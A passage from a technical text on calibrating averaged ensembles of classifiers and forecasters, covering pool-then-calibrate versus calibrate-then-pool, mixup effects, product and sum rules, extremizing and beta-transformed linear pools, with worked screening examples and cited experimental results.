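If the models are fully calibrated on a problem with many classes, the two-class proof applies to each class separately, so their average is uncalibrated for every class whose probability differs between models. Top-label calibration is a weaker condition than full calibration, so it needs a different argument.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, consider ensembles in which each member's mean confidence over all cases equals its accuracy. They prove that if the average of the members' probabilities also meets this condition, its accuracy can't exceed the members' mean accuracy.

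In each case, the average's confidence is the mean of the members' probabilities for the class the average predicts. A member's probability for that class is at most its confidence, which is its probability for its own predicted class. The average's confidence is therefore at most the mean of the members' confidences, and the same is true after taking the mean over all cases. If mean confidence equals accuracy for the average and for every member, the average's accuracy is at most the mean of the members' accuracies.

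Top-label calibration implies that mean confidence equals accuracy, so the result also applies to top-label calibrated models. People usually average models to make them more accurate. If the members are calibrated and averaging raises accuracy, the average's mean confidence must be too low by at least the gain in accuracy.

The average's confidence can be too low by more than the accuracy gained from averaging. If we add a model C to the example, with its own independent test that is also right for 80% of patients, the average of all three favors the majority's answer, and its accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%. Its mean confidence is only 0.704, which is 19.2 percentage points below its accuracy and twice the 9.6-point gain. An average can also be underconfident without being more accurate than its members. With just A and B, mean confidence is still 0.704, but accuracy stays at 80% if coin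 tosses settle the ties.

With more than two classes, top-label calibration of the members doesn't determine the average's confidence. Suppose one member outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes, and another outputs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their average predicts the middle class with confidence 0.45. If the first member output 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 instead, its predicted class and confidence would be the same, but the average's confidence would be 0.5. Top-label calibration doesn't constrain the probabilities below the top one, so it can't ensure that either 0.45 or 0.5 is correct.

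Wu and Gales also built an artificial test with a million cases, four classes and ten calibrated members. They drew each case's true class probabilities at random. Each member split the cases into its own random pairs and gave both cases in a pair the average of their true probabilities, which makes the member calibrated. When the ten outputs are averaged, half of each case's result comes from its own true probabilities and half from the mean of its ten partners' probabilities, which is close to 0.25 for every class. A class with a true probability of 0.65 therefore gets about 0.45. The averaged output had a calibration error of 0.070 over all four classes.

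### What averaging preserves

If every member's mean probability for a class equals how often that class occurs, averaging the members' probabilities preserves that equality. Wu and Gales contrast this with mean confidence, which averaging can lower because members may give their highest probabilities to different classes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the preserved property global balance and stress that it is strictly weaker than calibration.

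A screening programme shows how little it guarantees. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 people have cancer. Two models each flag 80% of the people with cancer and 10% of the others, again with independent errors. Each model flags 1,350 people, 400 of whom have cancer, so its calibrated output is 0.296 for them and 0.012 for everyone else. Averaging the two outputs gives:

| Flagged by | People | Average output | Cancers expected from the average | Actual cancers |
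|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 415 | 0.296 | 123 | 320 |
| One model | 1,870 | 0.154 | 288 | 160 |
| Neither model | 7,715 | 0.012 | 89 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 0.050 | 500 | 500 |

Of the people flagged by both models, 77% have cancer, but the models' average output for them is 0.296. A programme that checked only the total would not detect this error, and one that acted only on averages above 0.5 would miss all 320 cancers in this group.

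This example also shows that an average can be underconfident in one sense and overconfident in another. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* calls an average underconfident when it is too close to the base rate, and proves that correcting the average of distinct calibrated predictions always increases its variance. Here the correction would roughly double the standard deviation of the outputs, from 0.075 to 0.153. But the average is overconfident in its predicted class for people flagged by both models, where it predicts "no cancer" with a confidence of 0.704 and is right only 23% of the time. D is still negative overall, at −0.0076, because the other two groups outweigh this one. Multiplying every output by the same number wouldn't fix the average, because it is too low for people flagged by both models and too high for people flagged by only one.

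### Less confident is not the same as better calibrated

Averaging makes probabilities less confident whether or not the members are calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery explain this with Shannon entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least the average of the members' entropies. Whether the lower confidence improves calibration depends on how confident the members were to begin with. The inequality can't establish this because it doesn't involve the true labels.

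To see this, keep the two independent tests but change the models' outputs. Each model is still right 80% of the time, and when the two agree, they are still right 94.1% of the time:

| Each model's two possible outputs | ECE of each model | ECE of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.164 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 0.941 and 0.059 | 0.141 | 0 |
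| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.033 |

Averaging worsens the calibration of underconfident models and improves that of moderately overconfident ones. In the fourth row, the average of two clearly overconfident models is perfectly calibrated. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes calibrated members. In the identity, each member's D and the disagreement term both happen to be 0.125. In the last row, the models are so overconfident that their average is still overconfident. Averaging reduces confidence by an amount that depends on how much the members disagree, while the reduction needed for calibration depends on how overconfident they are, and the two amounts need not match.

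Hora studied human experts, who tended to be overconfident. In data from training exercises, the equally weighted average of their distributions was better calibrated than the individual distributions. Calibration improved rapidly up to five or six experts and only modestly after that. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found the opposite effect in neural networks that forecast the El Niño climate cycle. The individual networks were already well calibrated, and the ensembles had a higher ECE than almost all of them.

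## Averaging several networks, and whether to recalibrate before or after

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design that are trained separately on the same data and whose predictions are then averaged. Each member starts from different random weights and usually sees the training examples in a different order, so the members make partly different mistakes. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularized the method in 2017. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as one network, but it is nearly always more accurate. For several years, most researchers also believed that it was better calibrated.

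### Why ensembles looked well calibrated

The early studies mostly averaged networks that were overconfident. Averaging lowered their confidence and raised their accuracy, which narrowed the gap between the two. In a recent example, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, an omission that makes overconfidence worse. Single networks had an error rate of 8.1% and an ECE of 0.058, while averages of four had an error rate of 6.6% and an ECE of 0.018. With well-chosen weight decay, the single networks already had an ECE of 0.012, and averaging lowered it only to 0.009.

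If the members are already calibrated or underconfident, the same drop in confidence makes calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery argue that the early studies reported a benefit of averaging overconfident networks as if it were a general property of ensembles.

### Four ways to combine averaging and recalibration

Rahaman and Thiery compared four procedures. The simplest is to average the networks' predictions without recalibrating. Calibrate-then-pool fits a separate temperature to each network and then averages the results. Joint scaling also divides the logits before averaging, but it uses one temperature for all the networks, chosen to minimize the log loss of the average. Pool-then-calibrate averages the raw probabilities and then fits a temperature to the average.

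The average has no logits of its own, so pool-then-calibrate uses the logarithms of the averaged probabilities instead. If p̄_k is the averaged probability of class k, the new probability is

p_k = p̄_k^(1/T) / (p̄_1^(1/T) + … + p̄_K^(1/T)).

The two procedures give different results in the earlier example with two independent medical tests. When both models output 0.8, the correct probability is 0.941. Calibrate-then-pool gives 0.8, because both models are already calibrated and their fitted temperatures are 1. Pool-then-calibrate fits a temperature of 0.5, which squares the averaged probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to give 0.64 and 0.04, and dividing 0.64 by their sum gives 0.941. When the models disagree, the average is 0.5 and recalibration leaves it unchanged, which is also correct.

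Joint scaling uses the same temperature but applies it to each model before averaging, which raises each model's 0.8 to 0.941. Each model is then overconfident, since it is right only 80% of the time, but their average is calibrated.

Temperature scaling can't correct every averaged output. In the cancer screening example, people flagged by both models had an average output of 0.296, although 77% of them had cancer. A temperature of 0.5 would lower that output to 0.15. Isotonic regression could correct it, because the true cancer rate rises with the averaged output. Pool-then-calibrate specifies only the order of the steps, so one still has to choose a suitable calibration map.

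### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Rahaman and Thiery tested the order on ResNets trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images:

| Probabilities | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of raw networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Average of recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
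| Average of raw networks, then recalibrated | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Recalibrating the networks before averaging them made each one much better calibrated but made their average much worse calibrated. The average of the recalibrated networks had a higher ECE than a single network without recalibration. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points and lowered mean confidence. If the recalibrated networks' mean confidence was close to their accuracy of 70.8%, averaging must have lowered it by about 5.6 points to produce an ECE of 0.132.

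The raw average has a lower ECE than a single raw network, probably because averaging replaced overconfidence with a smaller amount of underconfidence. With an ECE of 0.098, the single networks' mean confidence can have been at most 80.6%, and averaging can't raise it. The average's mean confidence therefore exceeded its accuracy of 78.4% by at most 2.2 points, so its ECE of 0.059 must include some underconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery also report that the best temperature for the average was below 1 in all their experiments.

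Calibrate-then-pool had higher calibration error than pool-then-calibrate. It also had the worst log loss and Brier score of the three averages, though both were still far better than for a single network. Accuracy was the same for all three. Pool-then-calibrate can never change the average's predicted class. Scaling the networks first can change it, because a network whose confidence rises has more influence on the average, but the effect was too small to show in these experiments.

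### Small training sets and mixup

Most of the experiments by Rahaman and Thiery used small training sets, for which running many networks is cheap. They averaged 30 networks trained with strong mixup, which tends to make networks underconfident. This table compares a single network, the raw average, and pool-then-calibrate:

| Dataset | Labelled images | Accuracy, single and average | ECE, single | ECE, raw average | ECE, pool-then-calibrate |
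|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 66.5%, 70.7% | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 46.8%, 55.3% | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.021 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5,000 | 61.3%, 64.4% | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | 1,000 | 78.7%, 80.9% | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.035 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 500 | 89.3%, 90.5% | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.021 |

On every dataset, the raw average was more accurate than a single network but worse calibrated. Recalibration then brought its ECE below that of a single network, though only barely for the eye images.

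The CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain. The temperature came from just 50 images, and the ECE varied considerably with the choice of those images. Another table in the same paper gives 0.033 for the same setting.

The mistake was to combine mixup with averaging, which also lowers confidence, without checking the result. Mixup itself was useful. On the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a single network trained without it had an ECE of 0.207 and was less accurate than one trained with it. Pool-then-calibrate also worked better with mixup.

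On most measures and datasets, calibrate-then-pool did worse than joint scaling and pool-then-calibrate, which performed about equally well. The reliability diagrams for joint scaling show the same mechanism as the two-test example. The fitted temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, and averaging then removed the excess. Replacing the mean with a median, or with a mean that leaves out extreme predictions, didn't consistently help. Rahaman and Thiery still needed held-out labelled data, because temperatures fitted on the training images didn't improve calibration, even when those images were altered with mixup or other augmentation.

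### How many networks it takes

The identity behind the two-class proof also predicts how the drop in confidence depends on the number of networks. For M equally weighted networks, D falls by

(1 − 1/M) × the average squared difference between two networks.

Two networks therefore produce half of the largest possible drop, four produce 75%, eight produce 88% and fifteen produce 93%.

Rahaman and Thiery measured the ECE of raw averages of different sizes on the small CIFAR-10 set. It was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for four, 0.134 for eight and 0.139 for fifteen. If the largest possible increase is 0.070, the three larger averages reached 72%, 88% and 94% of it. This agrees surprisingly closely with the identity, which covers two classes and a different score. Because the ECE changes with the number of networks, a temperature fitted to an average of two or three will be wrong for an average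 of ten and should be refitted when members are added.

### Other ways of averaging, and a remedy during training

Underconfidence isn't specific to deep ensembles. SWAG and MC dropout get several sets of predictions from a single training run. SWAG records the network's weights late in training, fits a normal distribution to them and draws new networks from that distribution. MC dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random part of it each time. Rahaman and Thiery trained both with mixup on the full CIFAR datasets and compared the averages with the individual networks:

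| Method | Dataset | ECE, individual networks | ECE, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| SWAG | CIFAR-100 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| MC dropout | CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| MC dropout | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.091 |

At about the same time, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found the same problem with larger networks. They tested deep ensembles, MC dropout and BatchEnsemble, which saves memory and computation by having its members share most of their weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated. A single network trained with mixup was already underconfident, and an ensemble of such networks was even more underconfident. Label smoothing had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, particularly when it moved 20% or more of the target probability away from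 the correct class.

They explain this as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Soft labels train a network to be less confident even on clear images, which partly makes up for a single network's failure to account for what it hasn't learned. In an ensemble, disagreement between the members already reflects that kind of uncertainty, so soft labels correct for it a second time. AugMix, an augmentation method that blends distorted versions of one image and keeps its label, combines well with ensembles.

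Their remedy, CAMixup, applies mixup only to some classes. After each pass through the training data, it compares the network's accuracy and mean confidence for each class on held-out images. During the next pass, it uses mixup only for the classes where confidence is at least as high as accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup in more than 80% of the passes for cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, and in less than 10% for cars and ships.

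CAMixup cut the ECE of BatchEnsemble to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where BatchEnsemble had an ECE of 0.020 without mixup, 0.021 with it and 0.015 with CAMixup. On CIFAR-10, adding ordinary mixup to AugMix raised the ECE from 0.010 to 0.017, while adding CAMixup lowered it to 0.0045.

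CAMixup needs held-out labels throughout training, whereas pool-then-calibrate needs them only once and works on networks that are already trained. The two can also be combined, and Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup can further lower the calibration error on test images.

### When the order makes little difference

The CIFAR-100 experiment might suggest that every ensemble needs recalibration and that doing it in the wrong order is always disastrous. Wu and Gales found smaller and less regular effects on the same dataset. They trained ensembles of four network designs on 45,000 images, kept 5,000 for fitting temperatures, and measured the ECE of the averaged output:

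| Design | Accuracy | No recalibration | Temperature before averaging | One temperature after | Six temperatures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Wide ResNet | 83.5% | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

The DenseNet-121 ensemble barely needed recalibration, probably because its members were overconfident by about as much as averaging lowered their confidence, a coincidence that nobody could count on. Guo and colleagues had found LeNet to be nearly calibrated on its own. The raw average of the LeNet ensemble had by far the highest ECE, as one would expect if there was little overconfidence for averaging to remove.

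Scaling before averaging worked almost as well as scaling afterwards, whereas Rahaman and Thiery measured an ECE of 0.132 when they scaled first. This is probably because Wu and Gales chose these temperatures to suit the average, which would make the procedure a form of joint scaling. When they instead used the temperatures that were best for the members, the average was underconfident for every design they plotted. The best temperature for the average was also consistently lower than the best one for its members. So whether the temperature is chosen to calibrate the average or its members matters more than whether it is applied before or after averaging.

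The last column of the table uses a separate temperature for each of six ranges of the average's confidence, which helped two of the designs. Unlike a single temperature, this can correct an average that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. But two cases just either side of a boundary between ranges can swap places when ranked by confidence.

Because Wu and Gales fitted all their temperatures to the ECE, recalibration could make the log loss worse. For DenseNet-100, applying a single temperature after averaging lowered the ECE but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685.

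They also averaged the four designs, with weights fitted to the data. Each design was an ensemble of ten networks, already recalibrated. The combination had an accuracy of 83.75% and an ECE of 0.022, and rescaling it with a further temperature lowered the ECE to 0.012. The weighted mean accuracy of the four designs was 82.1%, so combining them gained 1.6 points. By the bound described earlier, if the members were calibrated, their average would be underconfident by at least that much. Recalibration is therefore needed after the last averaging step, even if the members were recalibrated before it.

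### Calibrated members in climate forecasting

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data to predict which of four phases the El Niño cycle would be in for each of the next 24 months. The individual networks were well calibrated without temperature scaling. Their averages were more accurate than any single member, but had a higher ECE than almost all of them.

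The averages were underconfident, mostly in forecasts for the next few months. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, they were more accurate than the best single network but had a worse log loss and Brier score. Training one network to forecast all 24 months at once was part of the cause. When the researchers trained separate networks for each forecast range, the averages no longer did worse on these two scores, but they were still underconfident.

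The size of the error depended on how many months ahead the forecast was, so they fitted a separate temperature to the average for each month. This brought the ensembles' ECE within the range of their members' and removed the deficit in log loss and Brier score. A single temperature for all 24 months would presumably have been a poor compromise, and the same may be true of other systems that use one set of networks for both easy and hard predictions.

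### Contrary evidence from mechanics

In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) found that averaging networks consistently improved calibration, while temperature scaling helped comparatively little. This is closer to the original view of ensembles. They used seven sets of computer simulations, and for each set they averaged ten networks trained to predict whether a column would buckle, which way it would buckle, or where a material would crack.

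The first finding fits the theory if their networks were overconfident. The second is harder to explain by overconfidence alone, because temperature scaling should also help a network that is simply too confident. Perhaps the networks were overconfident for some cases and underconfident for others, which no single temperature can correct. The crack predictions are a special case, since fewer than 3% of the pixels were damaged and the researchers replaced cross-entropy with a loss that measures the overlap between predicted and actual damage. These results show that temperature scaling doesn't always help an ensemble much, but they don't support recalibrating members first.

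### Tuning the networks as a group

People usually choose temperature and other settings for a single network and then apply them to a whole ensemble. This ignores the benefit of disagreement between networks, so it misses settings that make each network slightly worse but the average better. Fredsgaard and Schmidt call the resulting loss in performance the ensemble optimality gap.

They tested this on four tasks: classifying small photographs, molecules, forest types and news articles. The ensembles had four networks for the first two tasks and eight for the others. For three of the tasks, the best weight decay for the ensemble was lower than for a single network. Using it lowered the ECE on the photographs from 0.009 to 0.006. On the forest data, it reduced the error rate slightly but raised the ECE from 0.001 to 0.004. Finding the best value takes a lot of computation, since each candidate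 requires training a whole ensemble.

Early stopping usually ends each network's training when its own log loss on held-out data stops improving. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead trained all the networks side by side and stopped them when the log loss of their averaged predictions stopped improving. The networks then trained for longer, which generally worsened their individual calibration and log loss. But the average had a lower error rate and log loss on every task, and its ECE improved on three tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth. Fitting a temperature afterwards gave no significant further improvement. Joint stopping had apparently already made the networks about as overconfident as they need to be for their average to be well calibrated.

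For temperature scaling, they compared separate temperatures with a joint one, fitted to the log loss of the average. With 5% of the data held out, the averages had these ECEs:

| Task | No recalibration | Separate temperatures | Joint temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Molecules | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Forest types | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News articles | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

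Separate temperatures did the most harm on the news articles. They lowered the mean log loss of the individual networks from 0.322 to 0.289, but raised the log loss of their average from 0.235 to 0.242. A joint temperature did at least as well as separate ones on every task, but it was clearly better than leaving the average unadjusted only on the photographs. It made calibration worse on the molecules, perhaps because 5% of that dataset is only about 160 molecules. In a single comparison, pool-then-calibrate gave almost the same results as the joint temperature.

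### Which data to hold out

A joint temperature needs labelled cases that none of the networks has trained on, and holding out too few can be worse than not recalibrating. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt fitted a joint temperature to 50 CIFAR-10 images, the average log loss rose from 0.129 to 0.544 and varied widely between runs. The ensemble was wrong on about 4% of images, so a set of 50 contains about two mistakes, and the fitted temperature depends heavily on them. The set has a 12% chance of containing no mistakes. With pool-then-calibrate, the log loss would then keep falling as the temperature approached zero, and the fit would make the ensemble certain of every prediction.

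Holding out data leaves less for training, and with 20% held out, the error rate on the photographs rose from 4.1% to 4.7%. Fredsgaard and Schmidt generally got the best results by holding out between 1% and 5% of the data, using the same cases for every network.

They also tried two schemes in which every case helps to train at least some of the networks. In the first, each network holds out a different set of cases, which the other networks train on. This leaves no unseen cases for testing the average properly. This scheme gave the worst results for early stopping.

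In the second scheme, each network shares half of its held-out set with one neighbour and half with another, so that pairs of networks can be tested together. This saves data. With half of the molecules held out, the error rate was 18.8% with overlapping sets and 20.8% with a common set. But averaging two networks lowers confidence less than averaging eight, so a temperature chosen for pairs should leave the average of all eight underconfident. This may be why the overlapping sets gave an ECE of 0.028 on the news articles, compared with 0.021 for a common set.

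Separate held-out sets are even riskier if the networks share weights, as in BatchEnsemble. A case held out from one member is used to train the others, so it can still influence the first through the shared weights. Fredsgaard and Schmidt saw signs of this when the members started out too similar. Results were nearly as good on held-out images as on training images, but much worse on test images, and the average's ECE was between 0.050 and 0.055. When the members' own weights started with random signs, the members stayed more different, the held-out results became more realistic, and the ECE fell to about 0.022.

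## Products, votes and other ways to combine probabilities

If two models with independent tests both output 0.8, the correct probability can be 0.941, but any average of their outputs is 0.8. Multiplying the probabilities and renormalizing can give 0.941, but this method gives badly wrong probabilities when the models share evidence. Most other rules fall somewhere between averaging and multiplying.

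### The product rule

Suppose R models each receive a different piece of evidence about the same case, x_1 to x_R. Write π_k for the prior of class k, which is how common the class is before anyone looks at the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class k given all the evidence is proportional to

π_k × P(x_1, …, x_R | k).

If the pieces of evidence are independent within each class, the second factor is the product of P(x_1 | k) to P(x_R | k). The models don't output these numbers, but one can work them out. Model i's probability for class k, p_ik, is proportional to π_k × P(x_i | k), so P(x_i | k) is proportional to p_ik / π_k. Substituting this gives the product rule:

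combined p_k ∝ π_k × (p_1k / π_k) × … × (p_Rk / π_k).

Dividing the results by their sum over all classes makes them add to one.

Each output already contains the prior, so multiplying R outputs would count it R times. In the cancer screening example, 5% of people have cancer, and both models output 0.296 for the people they both flag. The rule gives 0.05 × (0.296 / 0.05)² = 1.75 for cancer and 0.95 × (0.704 / 0.95)² = 0.52 for no cancer. The combined probability of cancer is 1.75 / (1.75 + 0.52) = 0.77, which is the share of this group who have it. Multiplying the outputs without dividing out the repeated prior would give 0.15.

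The product rule becomes overconfident when the sources overlap, because it counts the shared evidence more than once. In the earlier example with models A and B, it always gives 0.941 when both output 0.8, whatever the relation between them:

| Relation between A and B | Correct probability when both output 0.8 | ECE of the average | ECE of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 1.00 | 0.120 | 0.035 |
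| Independent errors | 0.941 | 0.096 | 0 |
| B copies A for a random half of patients | 0.857 | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| B always copies A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.141 |

The product rule's error grows with the number of models. Ten copies of model A still average 0.8, but their product is 0.999999. The members of a deep ensemble are much more like copies than independent tests, because they process the same image and learned from the same data. If ten members all output 0.6 and the two classes are equally common, the product rule gives 0.983.

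### When to add and when to multiply

Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, distinguish two cases. Classifiers that use the same measurements all estimate the same probability, so it makes sense to average them to reduce estimation errors. Classifiers that use different measurements, such as a face and a voice, estimate different probabilities, and the ideal is to use all the evidence jointly.

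Kittler and colleagues studied the second situation and showed that adding can approximate multiplying when the evidence is weak. Suppose every output is close to the prior, so that p_ik = π_k(1 + δ_ik) with a small δ_ik. The product rule then gives π_k(1 + δ_1k) … (1 + δ_Rk). Multiplying this out and dropping all terms with two or more δs leaves

p_1k + … + p_Rk − (R − 1)π_k.

This is the sum rule. If all classes are equally common, it chooses the same class as the average.

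The derivation justifies using the average to choose a class, but not treating it as a probability. With two equally common classes and two outputs of 0.55, the sum rule and the product rule both give about 0.60, while the average is 0.55. With two outputs of 0.8, the evidence is no longer weak, and the sum rule gives an impossible probability of 1.1.

In practice, adding often works better than this theory suggests. Kittler and colleagues combined three systems that checked the identity of 37 people from the front of the face, its profile and the voice. Alone, the systems had equal error rates of 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.4%, measured at the threshold where a system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. The sum rule reduced the rate to 0.7%, while the product rule left it at 1.4%. Taking the highest probability, which some systems also do for patches, gave 12.2%, the same as the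 worst single system.

In a second test, with four classifiers of handwritten digits, the product rule did worse than any classifier alone. Sometimes one classifier gave the correct digit a probability of zero, which makes the whole product zero. Kittler and colleagues concluded that the sum rule performs best because it is the least sensitive to errors in the individual probabilities. For example, suppose there are two equally common classes, and two models should give one of them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the second model wrongly outputs 0.001. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.45, while the product, rescaled so that the two classes sum to 1, falls from 0.5 to 0.009. These experiments measured classification errors, so they don't show that the sum rule's probabilities were calibrated.

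### Averaging logits

A middle course is to average the members' logits and then apply the softmax. This gives the normalized geometric mean of their probabilities:

combined p_k ∝ (p_1k × … × p_Mk)^(1/M).

The two calculations agree because the logarithm of a softmax output is its logit minus a number that is the same for every class.

Averaging logits gives strong evidence more influence than averaging probabilities does, but it doesn't count copies as new evidence. If every member outputs 0.8, the result is 0.8, however many members there are. Here is how the three rules compare for two models and two equally common classes:

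| Outputs | Average of probabilities | Average of logits | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The last row shows that one extreme mistake can still dominate the result. The choice between the two averages affects the probability more than it affects the predicted class. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* that the arithmetic and geometric means always choose the same class when there are two classes and two classifiers.

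Averaging logits doesn't solve the problem of calibrated members either. When two independent tests both give 0.8, it gives 0.8 and not 0.941.

### Extremizing

Forecasters sometimes correct a combined probability by moving it further from the base rate, which they call extremizing. With two classes, one can do this on the log-odds scale:

combined log-odds = ℓ_0 + a × (ℓ̄ − ℓ_0),

where ℓ_0 is the log-odds of the base rate, ℓ̄ is the average of the members' log-odds, and a is greater than 1. If a is 1, this is just logit averaging. If a equals the number of models, it is the product rule. In the example with models A and B, the correct value is 1 if B always copies A, 1.29 if it copies A for half of the patients, and 2 if their errors are independent.

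The correction should move the average away from the base rate rather than away from one half. In the screening example, the average of 0.296 for people flagged by both models is below one half but far above the 5% base rate, so it has to rise. The result also depends on which average is extremized. For people flagged by only one model, the true cancer rate is 8.6%. With a = 2, extremizing the average log-odds gives exactly that rate, but extremizing the log-odds of the average probability gives 39%.

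The best amount of extremizing depends on how much the models' information overlaps. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) accounts for this overlap using a model with separate measures of the experts' bias, calibration, accuracy and dependence. The result is a weighted logarithmic pool, a weighted version of the geometric mean.

Sometimes even the product rule isn't extreme enough. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example in which two independent, normally distributed quantities jointly determine the probability of an event, and each forecaster knows one of them. If the two quantities each have a variance of 1 and both forecasters correctly report 0.8, the correct combined probability is 0.991. The product rule gives only 0.941 because it assumes that the quantities are independent within each class, whereas they are actually independent over all cases.

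The evidence from human forecasters is mixed. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that people's forecasts often differ more because of their information and ways of thinking than because of random noise, and they model forecasters as having partly overlapping information. If this is right, a plain average is usually too cautious and extremizing should help. If forecasters instead had the same information and differed only through noise, averaging could remove the noise and extremizing would be unnecessary.

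But averaging had already improved the calibration of Hora's overconfident experts, so extremizing could have undone some of that improvement. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) quote a 1993 study by Winkler and Poses, which found that simple averages seem to work at least as well as more elaborate methods. It therefore seems unwise to extremize by a fixed amount without checking that amount against past forecasts from the same group.

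### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible correction in 2010. Their beta-transformed linear pool takes a weighted average and passes it through a fitted curve:

p = B_α,β(w_1p_1 + … + w_Mp_M).

The weights are nonnegative and add to one. B_α,β is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1:

B_α,β(x) = ∫₀ˣ t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1) dt / ∫₀¹ t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1) dt.

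If α and β are both 1, the curve is a straight line and the result is the ordinary average. If they are equal and above 1, the curve is S-shaped and pushes probabilities away from one half. With both set to 3, the curve is 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵, which turns 0.8 into 0.942 and 0.2 into 0.058 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This is almost exactly the correction needed for the two independent tests. If α and β are unequal, the curve pushes probabilities away from a point other than one half.

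The method is a form of pool-then-calibrate that fits the weights and the curve together, usually by minimizing the log loss on past cases. Like any correction of an average, it can only use the averaged value. Its two-parameter curve also can't take every shape. In the screening example, a curve that is right for people flagged by one model and for people flagged by both would give the 7,715 people flagged by neither a cancer probability below one in a million, although 20 of them have cancer.

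Gneiting and Ranjan extended the method to forecasts of a number, where the curve transforms the averaged cumulative distribution. They tested it on simulated data with three calibrated forecasters, who shared one piece of information and each had another of their own. After fitting on 500 cases, they measured a log loss on 500 new ones of 1.992 for the best single forecaster, 1.922 for the weighted average and 1.886 for the beta-transformed pool. The plain average was too spread out, as their theorem requires, and the transformation removed nearly all of the excess spread.

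The method has also worked on real forecasts. *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues, 2022) combined 27 models that forecast the share of US doctor visits due to flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead. For each of three test seasons, the researchers fitted the combination to all earlier seasons. Methods with a beta transformation had better average log scores than plain or weighted averages at all four ranges, although their forecasts were somewhat too low. The researchers capped the penalty for any single forecast, as the official flu forecasting challenge does, so the score was not strictly proper.

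Wang and colleagues describe a long-standing puzzle in forecasting, in which equal weights often perform better than fitted weights that should be better in theory. Most of the evidence concerns forecasts of a single number, but errors in estimating weights from limited data affect probability forecasts too. With few labelled cases, it may be safer to keep equal weights and fit only the curve.

### Why a share of votes is not a probability

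Some systems let each model vote for its most probable class and report the share of votes as a probability. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is 0.6 for each case in a group, and a hundred models all correctly output 0.6. Every model votes for class 1, so the system reports a probability of 1.0 instead of 0.6.

The share of votes mainly reflects how much the models differ. If their outputs are normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 84% of them vote for class 1. If better training halves the standard deviation, about 98% do. The share therefore moves further from the true probability as the models become more accurate.

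Recalibration can only partly fix this. A map fitted on labelled cases can convert a unanimous vote to the rate at which such votes are right, say 85%. But it can't distinguish cases where all the models output 0.6 from cases where they all output 0.99, because the vote share is 1.0 in both. Averaging the probabilities preserves that difference.

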